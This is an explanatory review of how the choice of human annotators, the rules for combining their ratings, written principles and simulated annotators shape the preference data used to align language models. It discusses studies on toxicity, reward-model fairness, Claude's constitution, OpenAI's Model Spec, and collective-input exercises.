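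The pools in this experiment also weren't very different. Women agreed with one another about toxicity no more than men did, and neither group agreed much (0.38 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Pools that a developer chose for their opposing views would probably produce a larger gap. The pool comparisons also used less data. The study had 138 Black participants who rated five responses each, so the comparison by ethnicity can have used at most 690 ratings per group, compared with 5,475 when the researchers kept everyone's ratings. A small training set may change a model too little to show how different two groups are.

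### Why averaging did so well

The researchers interpret the success of keeping every rating as evidence that disagreement contains information about safety. The result for averaging counts against this, because averaging hides disagreement and still achieved 95 percent of the fall in toxicity. If three annotators rate a response 1, 1 and 4, the averaged record is 2, which does not show that one of them dissented.

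A more likely explanation is that majority vote works badly with three annotators and five options. When the ratings are 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. If every rating were equally likely, three independent annotators would give three different ratings 48 percent of the time. Real annotators agree more often than that, but on many items majority vote must still have amounted to picking one annotator's rating at random. This would explain why it did hardly better than the version that used one annotator's rating throughout. Averaging uses all three ratings, so one careless or unusual annotator affects it less. With 11 annotators, or with two options, majority vote might have done much better.

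The amount of data could also explain some of the results. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings between demographic groups but not between rules. Averaging and majority vote both leave one label per item, so quantity is unlikely to explain the difference between them. It could easily explain why training on unanimous items worked so badly, because only about 260 of the 1,761 items would qualify. One could check by training on every rating of 260 randomly chosen items. If toxicity again fell by only about 0.04, the cause would be the small data set rather than the demand for consensus.

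The results for rating scales have a similar problem, because the two-point version dropped all the neutral ratings. The researchers also note that converting ratings afterwards may not preserve their meaning, and people who see only two options may use them differently. The five-point scale's advantage over the two-point scale is more than twice its advantage over the three-point scale, but the paper gives almost the same p-value for both (0.0141 and 0.0140), so one of the p-values may be a misprint.

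### Lower toxicity and better service

Even a clean comparison of toxicity scores would not show whose values the models serve. GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores, and two human experts checked its scoring on 50 responses, with 85 percent agreement. Nobody asked women and men, or liberals and conservatives, whether they preferred the answers of the model trained on their own group's ratings.

Black participants were more likely than White participants to rate the same responses as emotionally aware. They may recognise emotional awareness in forms that GPT-4o-mini misses. If so, the models trained on their ratings may have scored lower because they learned a different idea of emotional awareness, and Black users might prefer those models' answers. Ali and colleagues call the higher score an improvement, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini has the right standard.

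Training on ratings of emotional awareness alone, without any toxicity ratings, also reduced toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on one annotator's toxicity ratings did. Much of the reduction may therefore come from teaching an uncensored model to prefer gentler answers of any kind. If so, the drop in toxicity is a poor measure of how well the model learned anyone's particular view of what is toxic.

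The training method had a large effect too. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. When they trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. The pool and the rule were the same with both methods, yet the difference of 0.139 is larger than the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

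The study's biggest limitation here is that the researchers never changed the pool and the rule together. They compared demographic groups only when they kept every rating, and compared rules only on the whole pool, so the experiment can't show whether choosing between women's and men's ratings would have mattered more or less under majority vote.

### Two pools and one ranking

In *Whose Gold?*, independent researcher Jha (2026) compared two pools of annotators who had judged the same items. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts who passed a screening judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 items, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these items. In MT-Bench, a smaller data set, the people who built the test and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent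 of comparable items.

A reader might infer that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, but two pairs of annotators from the same pool could produce a similar figure by chance. Suppose every annotator independently picks the same response 80 percent of the time. Among items on which both pairs are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

$$\frac{2\,(0.8)^2(0.2)^2}{\big(0.8^2+0.2^2\big)^2}\approx 0.11$$

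even though all four annotators come from one population. This calculation is not Jha's, and it ignores ties, but it shows that the 9.2 percent needs a comparison with two groups from a single pool. Better evidence of a real difference comes from three AI judges, which agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. If the pools had given equally careful answers by the same standards, the judges should have agreed with both equally often.

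MultiPref contains answers from six language models. Jha ranked the models by how often annotators preferred their answers, and got the same ranking from the experts' labels as from the crowdworkers'. Opposite judgments on individual items largely cancel when averaged, as they did in the toxicity ratings that Goyal and colleagues collected.

But the ranking could easily have changed. Switching pools moved individual models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Jha estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5 percent chance of swapping places, and four of the five neighbouring pairs were that close. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38 percent chance. The estimated chance of at least one change in the ranking is 28 percent with six models, 86 percent with ten and over 99.9 percent with twenty. The larger figures assume that the models spread evenly over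 the same range of win rates, and that changing the pool shifts each model's win rate independently.

The comparison between pools also depended on the rule for resolving splits. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all the items, so a developer needs a rule for deciding which response they jointly preferred. Across the five rules Jha tried, the share of items on which the pools favored opposite responses ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, though the annotators and their labels stayed the same. Under four of the rules, changing the pool did not change the ranking of models. Under the fifth, which counted any split involving response A as a win for A and any split between a tie and response B as a tie, it changed the rank of four of the six models.

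Jha dismisses this last result as an artefact because the labels in MultiPref favour B over A by 1.78 to 1. The imbalance is a good reason not to use the convention. But a developer who adopted the convention without noticing this would have blamed the annotators for a change that depended just as much on the rule.

These findings concern the evaluation of finished models. Jha suspects that disputes over single items also affect reward model training, because training uses each item's label, but did not test this.

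### When keeping the labels apart doesn't help

If majority vote were the main fault, classifiers trained on unaggregated labels should do noticeably better. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* using HateXplain, a public set of 20,148 posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal.

Annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6 percent of the disputed posts in the test set, with none choosing "normal". They also marked the words that led them to their labels, and when two of them disagreed about one of these posts, they usually marked many of the same words. They seem to have read the post in the same way but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hate speech. Three annotators per post are too few to show whether that difference reflects culture or personal habit.

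The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of annotators who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

| Classifier | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hate or offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
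| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate outputs | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that majority vote causes the drop in accuracy on disputed posts and that developers must change how they collect labels, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Disputed posts are hard for anyone to classify by a single standard. When three annotators split two to one, one of them picked at random matches the winning label only 67 percent of the time. Scoring classifiers against the winning label also counts the dissenter's label as an error, so a classifier that represented minority views well would score badly.

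The researchers also averaged all 106 separate outputs to classify a post, so they aggregated annotators' disagreement after training instead of before it. They acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views and suggest jury learning as a better test. But HateXplain doesn't identify annotators' backgrounds, so they could not try jury learning or compare pools of annotators.

The rule most clearly affected the classifiers' confidence. All three made many mistakes distinguishing hate from offence, but the one trained on majority labels assigned much higher confidence to its wrong answers. A moderation system that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore send fewer of that classifier's mistakes for review.

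### How well reward models match different groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, came closer to measuring how well models serve different people. They checked how often each of nine public reward models ranked two responses in the same order as the PRISM participant who had scored them. They then compared these agreement rates across groups defined by nine attributes, such as age, religion and education.

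Religion produced the widest gaps. The best-matched religious group was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points ahead of the worst-matched one, depending on the reward model. For gender, the gap was 0.8 to 5.6 points. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the gap between the highest and lowest of many small groups tends to be wider by chance than the gap between a few large ones. For one reward model, a religious gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may match a group poorly because its members asked about harder or more contested subjects.

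Two of the reward models started from the same Mistral language model but learned from different preference data. Their widest religious gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points, so the data seems to make a difference. But the two data sets may differ in their prompts and responses as well as their annotators, so this comparison doesn't show whether the annotator pool caused the difference.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair two reward models without changing the pool or the rule. They had language models answer controversial questions as members of different groups, then trained the reward models to score these answers more equally. For one reward model, the average gap between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But its score on a standard test of ordinary chat comparisons fell from 91.6 to 81.8 out of 100, and it did worse on safety and reasoning too.

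The researchers point out that a reward model could meet the fairness target perfectly by giving every response the same score. Such a model would be useless to every group. Less extreme fixes may also narrow a gap partly by matching the preferences of the best-served groups less well. An audit should therefore report how well a model serves each group as well as the difference between groups.

### A crossed audit

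None of these studies varies both the pool and the rule and then surveys each group about the result. To do that, a developer needs at least four models, one for each combination of two pools and two rules.

Both pools should judge the same responses to the same prompts, with the same number of annotators per item. The developer should train all four models from the same starting model with the same method, and compare them at a similar distance from it, because a rule that produces larger gaps between scores will move a model further even when β is the same.

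Holding the amount of data fixed takes some care, because different rules produce different numbers of training records. If three annotators judge each item, keeping every label gives three records per item and majority vote gives one. The developer can include each winning label three times, which equalises the length of training without adding information. If a rule discards items, as full consensus does when annotators disagree, the developer can randomly cut the other data sets to the same size.

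It also helps to split one pool into random halves and train a model on each. Any difference between those two models comes from chance, so a difference between models trained on separate pools has to be larger than that to suggest that the pools themselves differ.

New people from each group should then judge the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The developer could ask them to accept or reject each answer, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia. An AI judge would be cheaper, but Jha's results suggest it may agree with one pool more than another. Acceptance is the right measure when the developer wants to serve people's values, but if the annotators were estimating facts, the audit should measure whether the answers are correct.

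For each group, let S be the percentage of answers its members accept, with a first subscript for the pool and a second for the rule. The average effects of changing the pool and changing the rule are

$$\text{pool effect}=\tfrac12\big[(S_{21}-S_{11})+(S_{22}-S_{12})\big]$$

$$\text{rule effect}=\tfrac12\big[(S_{12}-S_{11})+(S_{22}-S_{21})\big]$$

The interaction is the extra benefit of changing the pool when the rule has changed too:

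$$\text{interaction}=(S_{22}-S_{12})-(S_{21}-S_{11})$$

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose the audit covers questions like the one about the father, in a population where 60 percent belong to the independence group and 40 percent to the duty group. The duty group makes up 10 percent of the narrow pool and 40 percent of the wide pool.

| Pool and rule (invented figures) | Accepted by independence group | Accepted by duty group |
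|---|---|---|
| Narrow pool, majority vote | 80% | 30% |
| Wide pool, majority vote | 79% | 33% |
| Narrow pool, max–min | 76% | 36% |
| Wide pool, max–min | 72% | 58% |

For the duty group, the average pool effect is 12.5 points, the average rule effect is 15.5 and the interaction is 19. Widening the pool alone gains the group 3 points, because majority vote discards what the extra members say. Changing the rule alone gains 6, because max–min can't do much for a group with so few labels that the developer is unsure what it wants. A developer who tried only one change might conclude that recruitment is a waste of money or that aggregation hardly matters. Changing both gains the duty group 28 points, but the independence group loses 8. Whether that loss is fair depends on the claims of the two groups, which the audit can't settle.

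A developer who started with the wide pool and max–min would get the opposite impression. Narrowing the pool would lose 22 points and returning to majority vote would lose 25, so either step would seem to account for nearly the whole benefit. Tests that change one step at a time, as Ali and colleagues' did, can therefore understate or overstate each step's contribution.

Work on factual labels already shows interactions like this. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation that tested three aggregation rules with different populations of annotators. One of the rules, Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. When no annotator was adversarial, it was 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points when two of the twelve annotators were adversarial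 and annotators missed correct matches more often than they reported false ones. The benefit of a better rule therefore depended on who was in the pool, although these labels had right answers, which questions of family duty may not have.

### Choosing the pools and reading a null result

An audit that compares only two pools can miss an effect. Under majority vote, for example, widening the pool may change almost nothing unless a group gains or loses a majority. The developer should therefore test several mixtures of annotators. If its records link labels to annotators, it can create these mixtures by sampling groups in different proportions from one large pool, without recruiting anyone else.

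The audit also needs enough judgments. If a group accepts about half of the answers and gives n independent judgments on each model, the standard error of the interaction is about 100/√n percentage points. With 400 judgments, that is 5 points, so only an interaction of more than about 10 points could be clearly distinguished from chance. Two groups and four models would then require 3,200 judgments, or $1,600 at 50 cents each. Training each model several times would add to the cost, but a developer who trained each only once could mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of the pool or the rule.

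If widening the pool helps under every rule the developer tries, recruitment is the obvious place to spend money. If changing the rule helps with every pool, the developer can improve the model with the annotators it already has. The results are harder to interpret if both changes have only a small effect.

The developer may have divided people by the wrong attribute. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes 550 annotators, mostly in the United States and Britain, who chose the better of two actions in everyday situations. All the demographic groups the researchers recorded chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Pools that differed only in those demographic attributes would probably produce similar models, though groups with similar overall rates can still make opposite choices in particular situations. Pools whose members held different views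 on the subject might still produce different models.

The cause may also be a step that the audit held fixed. For example, the responses may have been too similar to reveal what annotators disagree about, so the developer should repeat the audit with more varied responses before concluding that the pool and the rule don't matter.

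## When written principles and AI judges do the annotators' work

A developer can also write down principles for how a model should behave and have an AI judge apply them, as in constitutional AI. Fortune (2026) describes another use of the principles, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers during training. No annotator has to compare the two responses about the father. But the developer still has to choose who writes the principles and how to settle disagreements among the writers, just as it would otherwise have to choose annotators and a rule for combining their judgments.

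The judge also has to interpret the principles. "Respect the user's autonomy" seems to favour the response that helps the daughter refuse, unless the judge takes autonomy to include hearing the case for duty first. Judges learn to interpret such phrases partly from human preference data, so annotators still influence the result, though not equally. Jha's AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts.

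### Who writes Claude's constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues). Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

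The byline of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Reviewers like these can point out what the company has missed, but they are not a representative sample of Claude's users. Claude models also contributed, so if one has picked up a slanted view of family duty, its suggestions could carry that view into the text that trains its successor.

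OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also takes feedback from online forms, published criticism and surveys. It combines employees' judgments roughly by having them negotiate until they agree. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often employees agree once they write down the tradeoffs precisely, though agreement within one company is weak evidence that outsiders would agree.

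The Model Spec separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. The daughter could tell the model to argue her father's side, so a default she dislikes is less of a problem for her than a hard rule would be. But she has to know she can change it, and OpenAI itself calls defaults powerful.

### Principles that two opinion groups can share

Anthropic gave the public a larger part in 2023 in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They couldn't reply to one another, which prevented anyone from dominating the discussion but also meant that they couldn't debate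 the statements.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers then selected statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. If A_g members of group g agree with a statement, out of V_g who voted on it, its score is

$$\text{score}=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing a score near 0 or 1. With many votes, the score is close to the product of the groups' agreement rates. These invented figures for the independence group (60 percent of people) and the duty group (40 percent) show how it differs from an ordinary vote:

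| Statement (invented figures) | Independence group agrees | Duty group agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help users refuse their family's demands | 95% | 30% | 69% | 0.29 |
| Explain both views of family duty | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
| Remind users what they owe their parents | 10% | 90% | 42% | 0.09 |

The first statement wins on overall support, but the second wins on group-aware consensus. Group size doesn't affect the product, so the order would be the same if the duty group were 1 percent of the population. The rule resembles max–min in that respect, but it doesn't give either group a veto. A statement with 100 percent support in one group and 45 percent in the other would score 0.45 and beat the compromise. The rule also can't protect a minority that Polis doesn't identify as a group. If people who believe in family duty are scattered across both groups because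 they disagree about everything else, they count as ordinary dissenters.

The researchers merged similar statements, reworded the remaining statements as instructions for an AI judge, and trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. Those tests don't measure whether either opinion group preferred that model.

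Users can still ask about a subject when the statement on it was left out as too divisive. Suppose the first and third statements miss the cutoff, and the researchers set it high enough that the second does too. The judge must still rank the responses about the father, so it applies a broader principle, such as being helpful, and interprets it as its own training taught it to. The public's votes then decide only the questions on which people mostly agreed, and the judge's developer decides the rest.

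Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded exercise on divisive subjects. The organisers asked 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, how a chatbot should respond to cases such as a request for abortion advice. They compiled the moral intuitions that emerged as "wisest" into a structure they call a moral graph. This method doesn't avoid hard cases, but a minority that rejects the crowd's idea of wisdom can still lose in every one.

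### What OpenAI did with a thousand people's rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, which excludes most of the world, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each participant ranked four responses to each of five to twenty prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, so the four varied more than samples from one model usually would.

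To compare participants' rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time on average. They agreed less on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure has two weaknesses as evidence of public support. OpenAI concedes that the ranker was earlier trained on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the text, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The average may also hide a minority who agreed with the ranker far less often.

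OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted amendments, and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants wanting the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but having a researcher read every response isn't practical with a million participants.

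Both methods looked for preferences that participants shared. Collective Constitutional AI had a formula for statements that divided people, while OpenAI acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone on some questions and left those for future research.

Employees then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. One adopted change clarified the wording on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary. Employees did not adopt two proposals that participants supported. According to LLMBase, a secondary source, one would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and the other would have allowed erotica. OpenAI's rules on political campaigning still ban campaign messages written for individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews them.

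OpenAI's defence is that participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone may see no harm in one tailored political message and still object to a machine that sends ten million. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as final and to go back to the participants with the argument about scale, but OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of the hierarchy, which users can't override.

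### Four criteria per question

Five months later, OpenAI released more data from the same participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could write their own. The full data set has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some that contradict each other. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps only the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, up to four per prompt.

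Averaging treats a bitter dispute much like indifference. Suppose sixteen people rate the criterion "tell the daughter she is free to refuse". Ten give it +8 and six give it −8, so its average is +2. If all sixteen give "use a warm tone" +3, the tone criterion ranks higher, even though people feel more strongly about the other one. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in the pool.

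Their examples show this happening. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant-written criterion asked for the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice. The core version omits this criterion but keeps a request for simple analogies. Another user asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would hardly see those as compatible. A developer may have good reasons to insist on equal treatment, but it should then present that as its own policy and not as something the crowd agreed on.

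The full version has a different problem when it produces a score. It weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that sixteen people rate at 3 has a weight of 6, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 has a weight of 10. This prevents majorities from overriding individuals, but it also gives one participant with strong views a great deal of influence.

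In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking better than they matched individual preferences, ordering about 75 percent of pairs correctly. The full and core versions did equally well, but this may not mean that the discarded criteria hardly matter. Every response in the test was either the crowd's earlier favourite or a rewrite of it, so a participant who disliked that favourite had little else to choose.

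### Asking a model to answer as somebody else

The public exercises still needed a thousand people each. Simulating annotators would be cheaper. A developer could, for example, tell a language model to judge a response as a 70-year-old Malaysian woman would. If this works, the developer could fill any gap in its annotator pool within minutes.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested the idea on human ratings of toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and emotion. They gave five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters every combination of the attributes recorded for each annotator, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On toxicity, four of the five models improved with some combination. Mistral did best, with its agreement rising from 0.276 without demographic information to 0.323 when the prompt included sexual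 orientation or gender identity and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best without demographic information, and adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

Models usually did best with one to three attributes and worse with all eight. Luck may explain some of this, because the comparison takes the best combination of each size, and there are 56 ways to choose three attributes but only one way to use all eight. It can't explain everything, since there are even more combinations of four, and those didn't do best. This is a problem for anyone hoping to simulate a precisely described person, because adding detail made the imitation worse.

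Kamruzzaman and colleagues checked which words pushed different groups towards a given label. Their most important finding is that demographic prompts could improve agreement when groups reacted to the same words in similar ways, but tended not to when groups reacted in opposite ways. Developers need simulated annotators most when groups disagree, and these models seem to have imitated annotators worst in those cases. The models were small, so larger ones may do better, but developers should check before relying on them.

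### From survey answers to preference pairs

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulator much more information. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each pairing of a person with a group of related questions, a language model received the person's answers and demographic profile, then wrote a user's dilemma, a response that person would prefer and one they would reject. The data set has about 500,000 such preference pairs.

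The half million pairs are based on 2,000 people, or about 250 pairs each. A religious minority that makes up 2 percent of a country would have about two members in that country's sample, and writing more dilemmas wouldn't add more members. The survey records real opinions, but the model has to predict how they apply to each dilemma. A respondent might say that family is very important, and the model then has to predict whether she would want the daughter to take in her father.

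To check that the survey's content survived, Agarwal and colleagues tried to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. They were right 89.4 percent of the time using the survey answers and 78.0 percent using the generated responses, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The generated data therefore retain much of what distinguishes countries, though part of the 78 percent could come from local details that the model added because it was given the respondent's profile. In the generated responses, people from the same country also differed from one another about as much as they did in the survey. This is reassuring about variety, but the comparison would not detect whether the model had swapped two people's opinions.

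Training Llama 3.1 8B on one country's pairs brought its answers closer to that country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values among middle managers. Its error was up to 27.7 percent lower than that of strong alternatives. GPT-5 Mini graded the answers but was also one of the three models that had written the training data, so the researchers asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge the answers. The participants found the new models' answers more representative of their country's values.

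Those evaluators chose the response more typical of values commonly held in their country, not the one they preferred. A model could do very well on that question by giving every Indian user the most typical Indian answer. PLURAL lets a developer train on more countries, which is useful where the developer has no annotators, but each country's model still merges 100 people into one set of answers.

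### How a simulator's slant spreads

Synthetic judgments can also carry the preferences of the model that produced them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers, varying one group's share of the data from 0 to 100 percent. On questions the training covered, the models' answers leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. Supervised training and DPO exaggerated the imbalance more than training sequences ending in GRPO did. The researchers used each group's majority answer as its opinion, so the training data left out dissent within groups.

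When the researchers used these models to train smaller ones, the smaller models acquired the same leanings, even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer that fills gaps in its annotator pool with simulated annotators may therefore pass on the simulator's leanings without seeing them in the labels.

Further training on balanced data may not correct a model's slant. A second round of supervised training on an evenly split data set removed an existing preference, but DPO on the same data changed models little. To bring a strongly slanted model back to the middle with DPO, the researchers had to use data in which the opposing group had a clear majority.

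### Spending a small budget on the people simulators get wrong

If real judgments are expensive and simulated ones are unreliable, it makes sense to buy real judgments where the simulator is likely to be wrong. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called welfare-aware preference acquisition. A simulator first predicts every person's preference on every pair of responses. The developer then replaces as many predictions as the budget allows, say 20 percent, with people's own answers.

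Each person i has a score U_i, which is 1 if their labels are all correct and falls as the simulator's predictions get worse. The value of buying one more label from that person is roughly

$$\text{expected correction}\times w_i\times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

where w_i is larger for members of any group the developer wants to favour. The last factor favours people whom the simulator represents badly. With ρ at 1 it has no effect, and as ρ falls it matters more. The method repeatedly buys the label with the highest value and updates that person's score.

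These are the results for one of the four main collections of simulated people, on a scale of 0 to 100. The favoured group is a random tenth of the population:

| Labels bought (Roleplay-Africa, 20% budget) | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Largest expected correction, everyone equal | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
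| Extra weight for favoured and badly represented people | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Most of the benefit to the worst-represented tenth comes from predicting where the simulator errs, without giving anyone extra weight. Lowering ρ from 1, which favours nobody, to −5 raised that group's score by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the collections. The formula suggests that the gain is small because, at the starting scores in the table, a person in that group gets only about 25 percent more weight than an average person, so a slightly larger correction for someone else easily takes priority.

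Ding and colleagues then trained models on the mixed labels with DPO. Buying 20 percent of the labels recovered 75 to 86 percent of the improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought. But the choice of whom to favour had almost no effect by this stage. In the two collections where the researchers varied the weights, no score changed by more than 0.13 points for the people in the training data. A developer could announce that it gives more weight to a neglected group, and buy labels accordingly, without producing a noticeably different model.

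The experiments collected no training labels from real people. The "human" preferences in these datasets are synthetic, and the researchers revealed them as if someone had just answered. Thirteen people did rank some of the trained models' responses, but they ranked them by how well they would suit an imaginary person.

There is also a blind spot in how the method finds errors. It compares the simulator's predictions with those of three other language models. Suppose the simulator is 90 percent sure that a woman prefers the response that helps the daughter refuse, and the other models on average agree. The expected error is then

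$$0.9\,(0.1)^2+0.1\,(0.9)^2=0.09$$

If she prefers the response about duty, the true error is 0.81, nine times the expected error. Had the other models been evenly divided, the expected error would have been 0.41 and the developer would probably have asked her. The method therefore selects people whose preferences the models disagree about, and it can miss people whose preferences all the models predict wrongly in the same way. Setting aside part of the budget for people chosen at random would give the developer some chance of finding them.

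Such a random sample also shows how much precision the simulation adds. Suppose 70 percent of 10,000 simulated members of the duty group accept C. The developer then asks 100 real members, and 55 accept it, though the simulator had predicted 72 for the same 100. Subtracting this 17-point error from the simulated 70 percent gives a corrected estimate of 53 percent. If the simulator was wrong about 27 of the 100 people, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 points, no better than using the 100 real answers alone. If it had been wrong about only five, all in the same direction, the standard error would be about 2 points, as precise as asking roughly 500 people.
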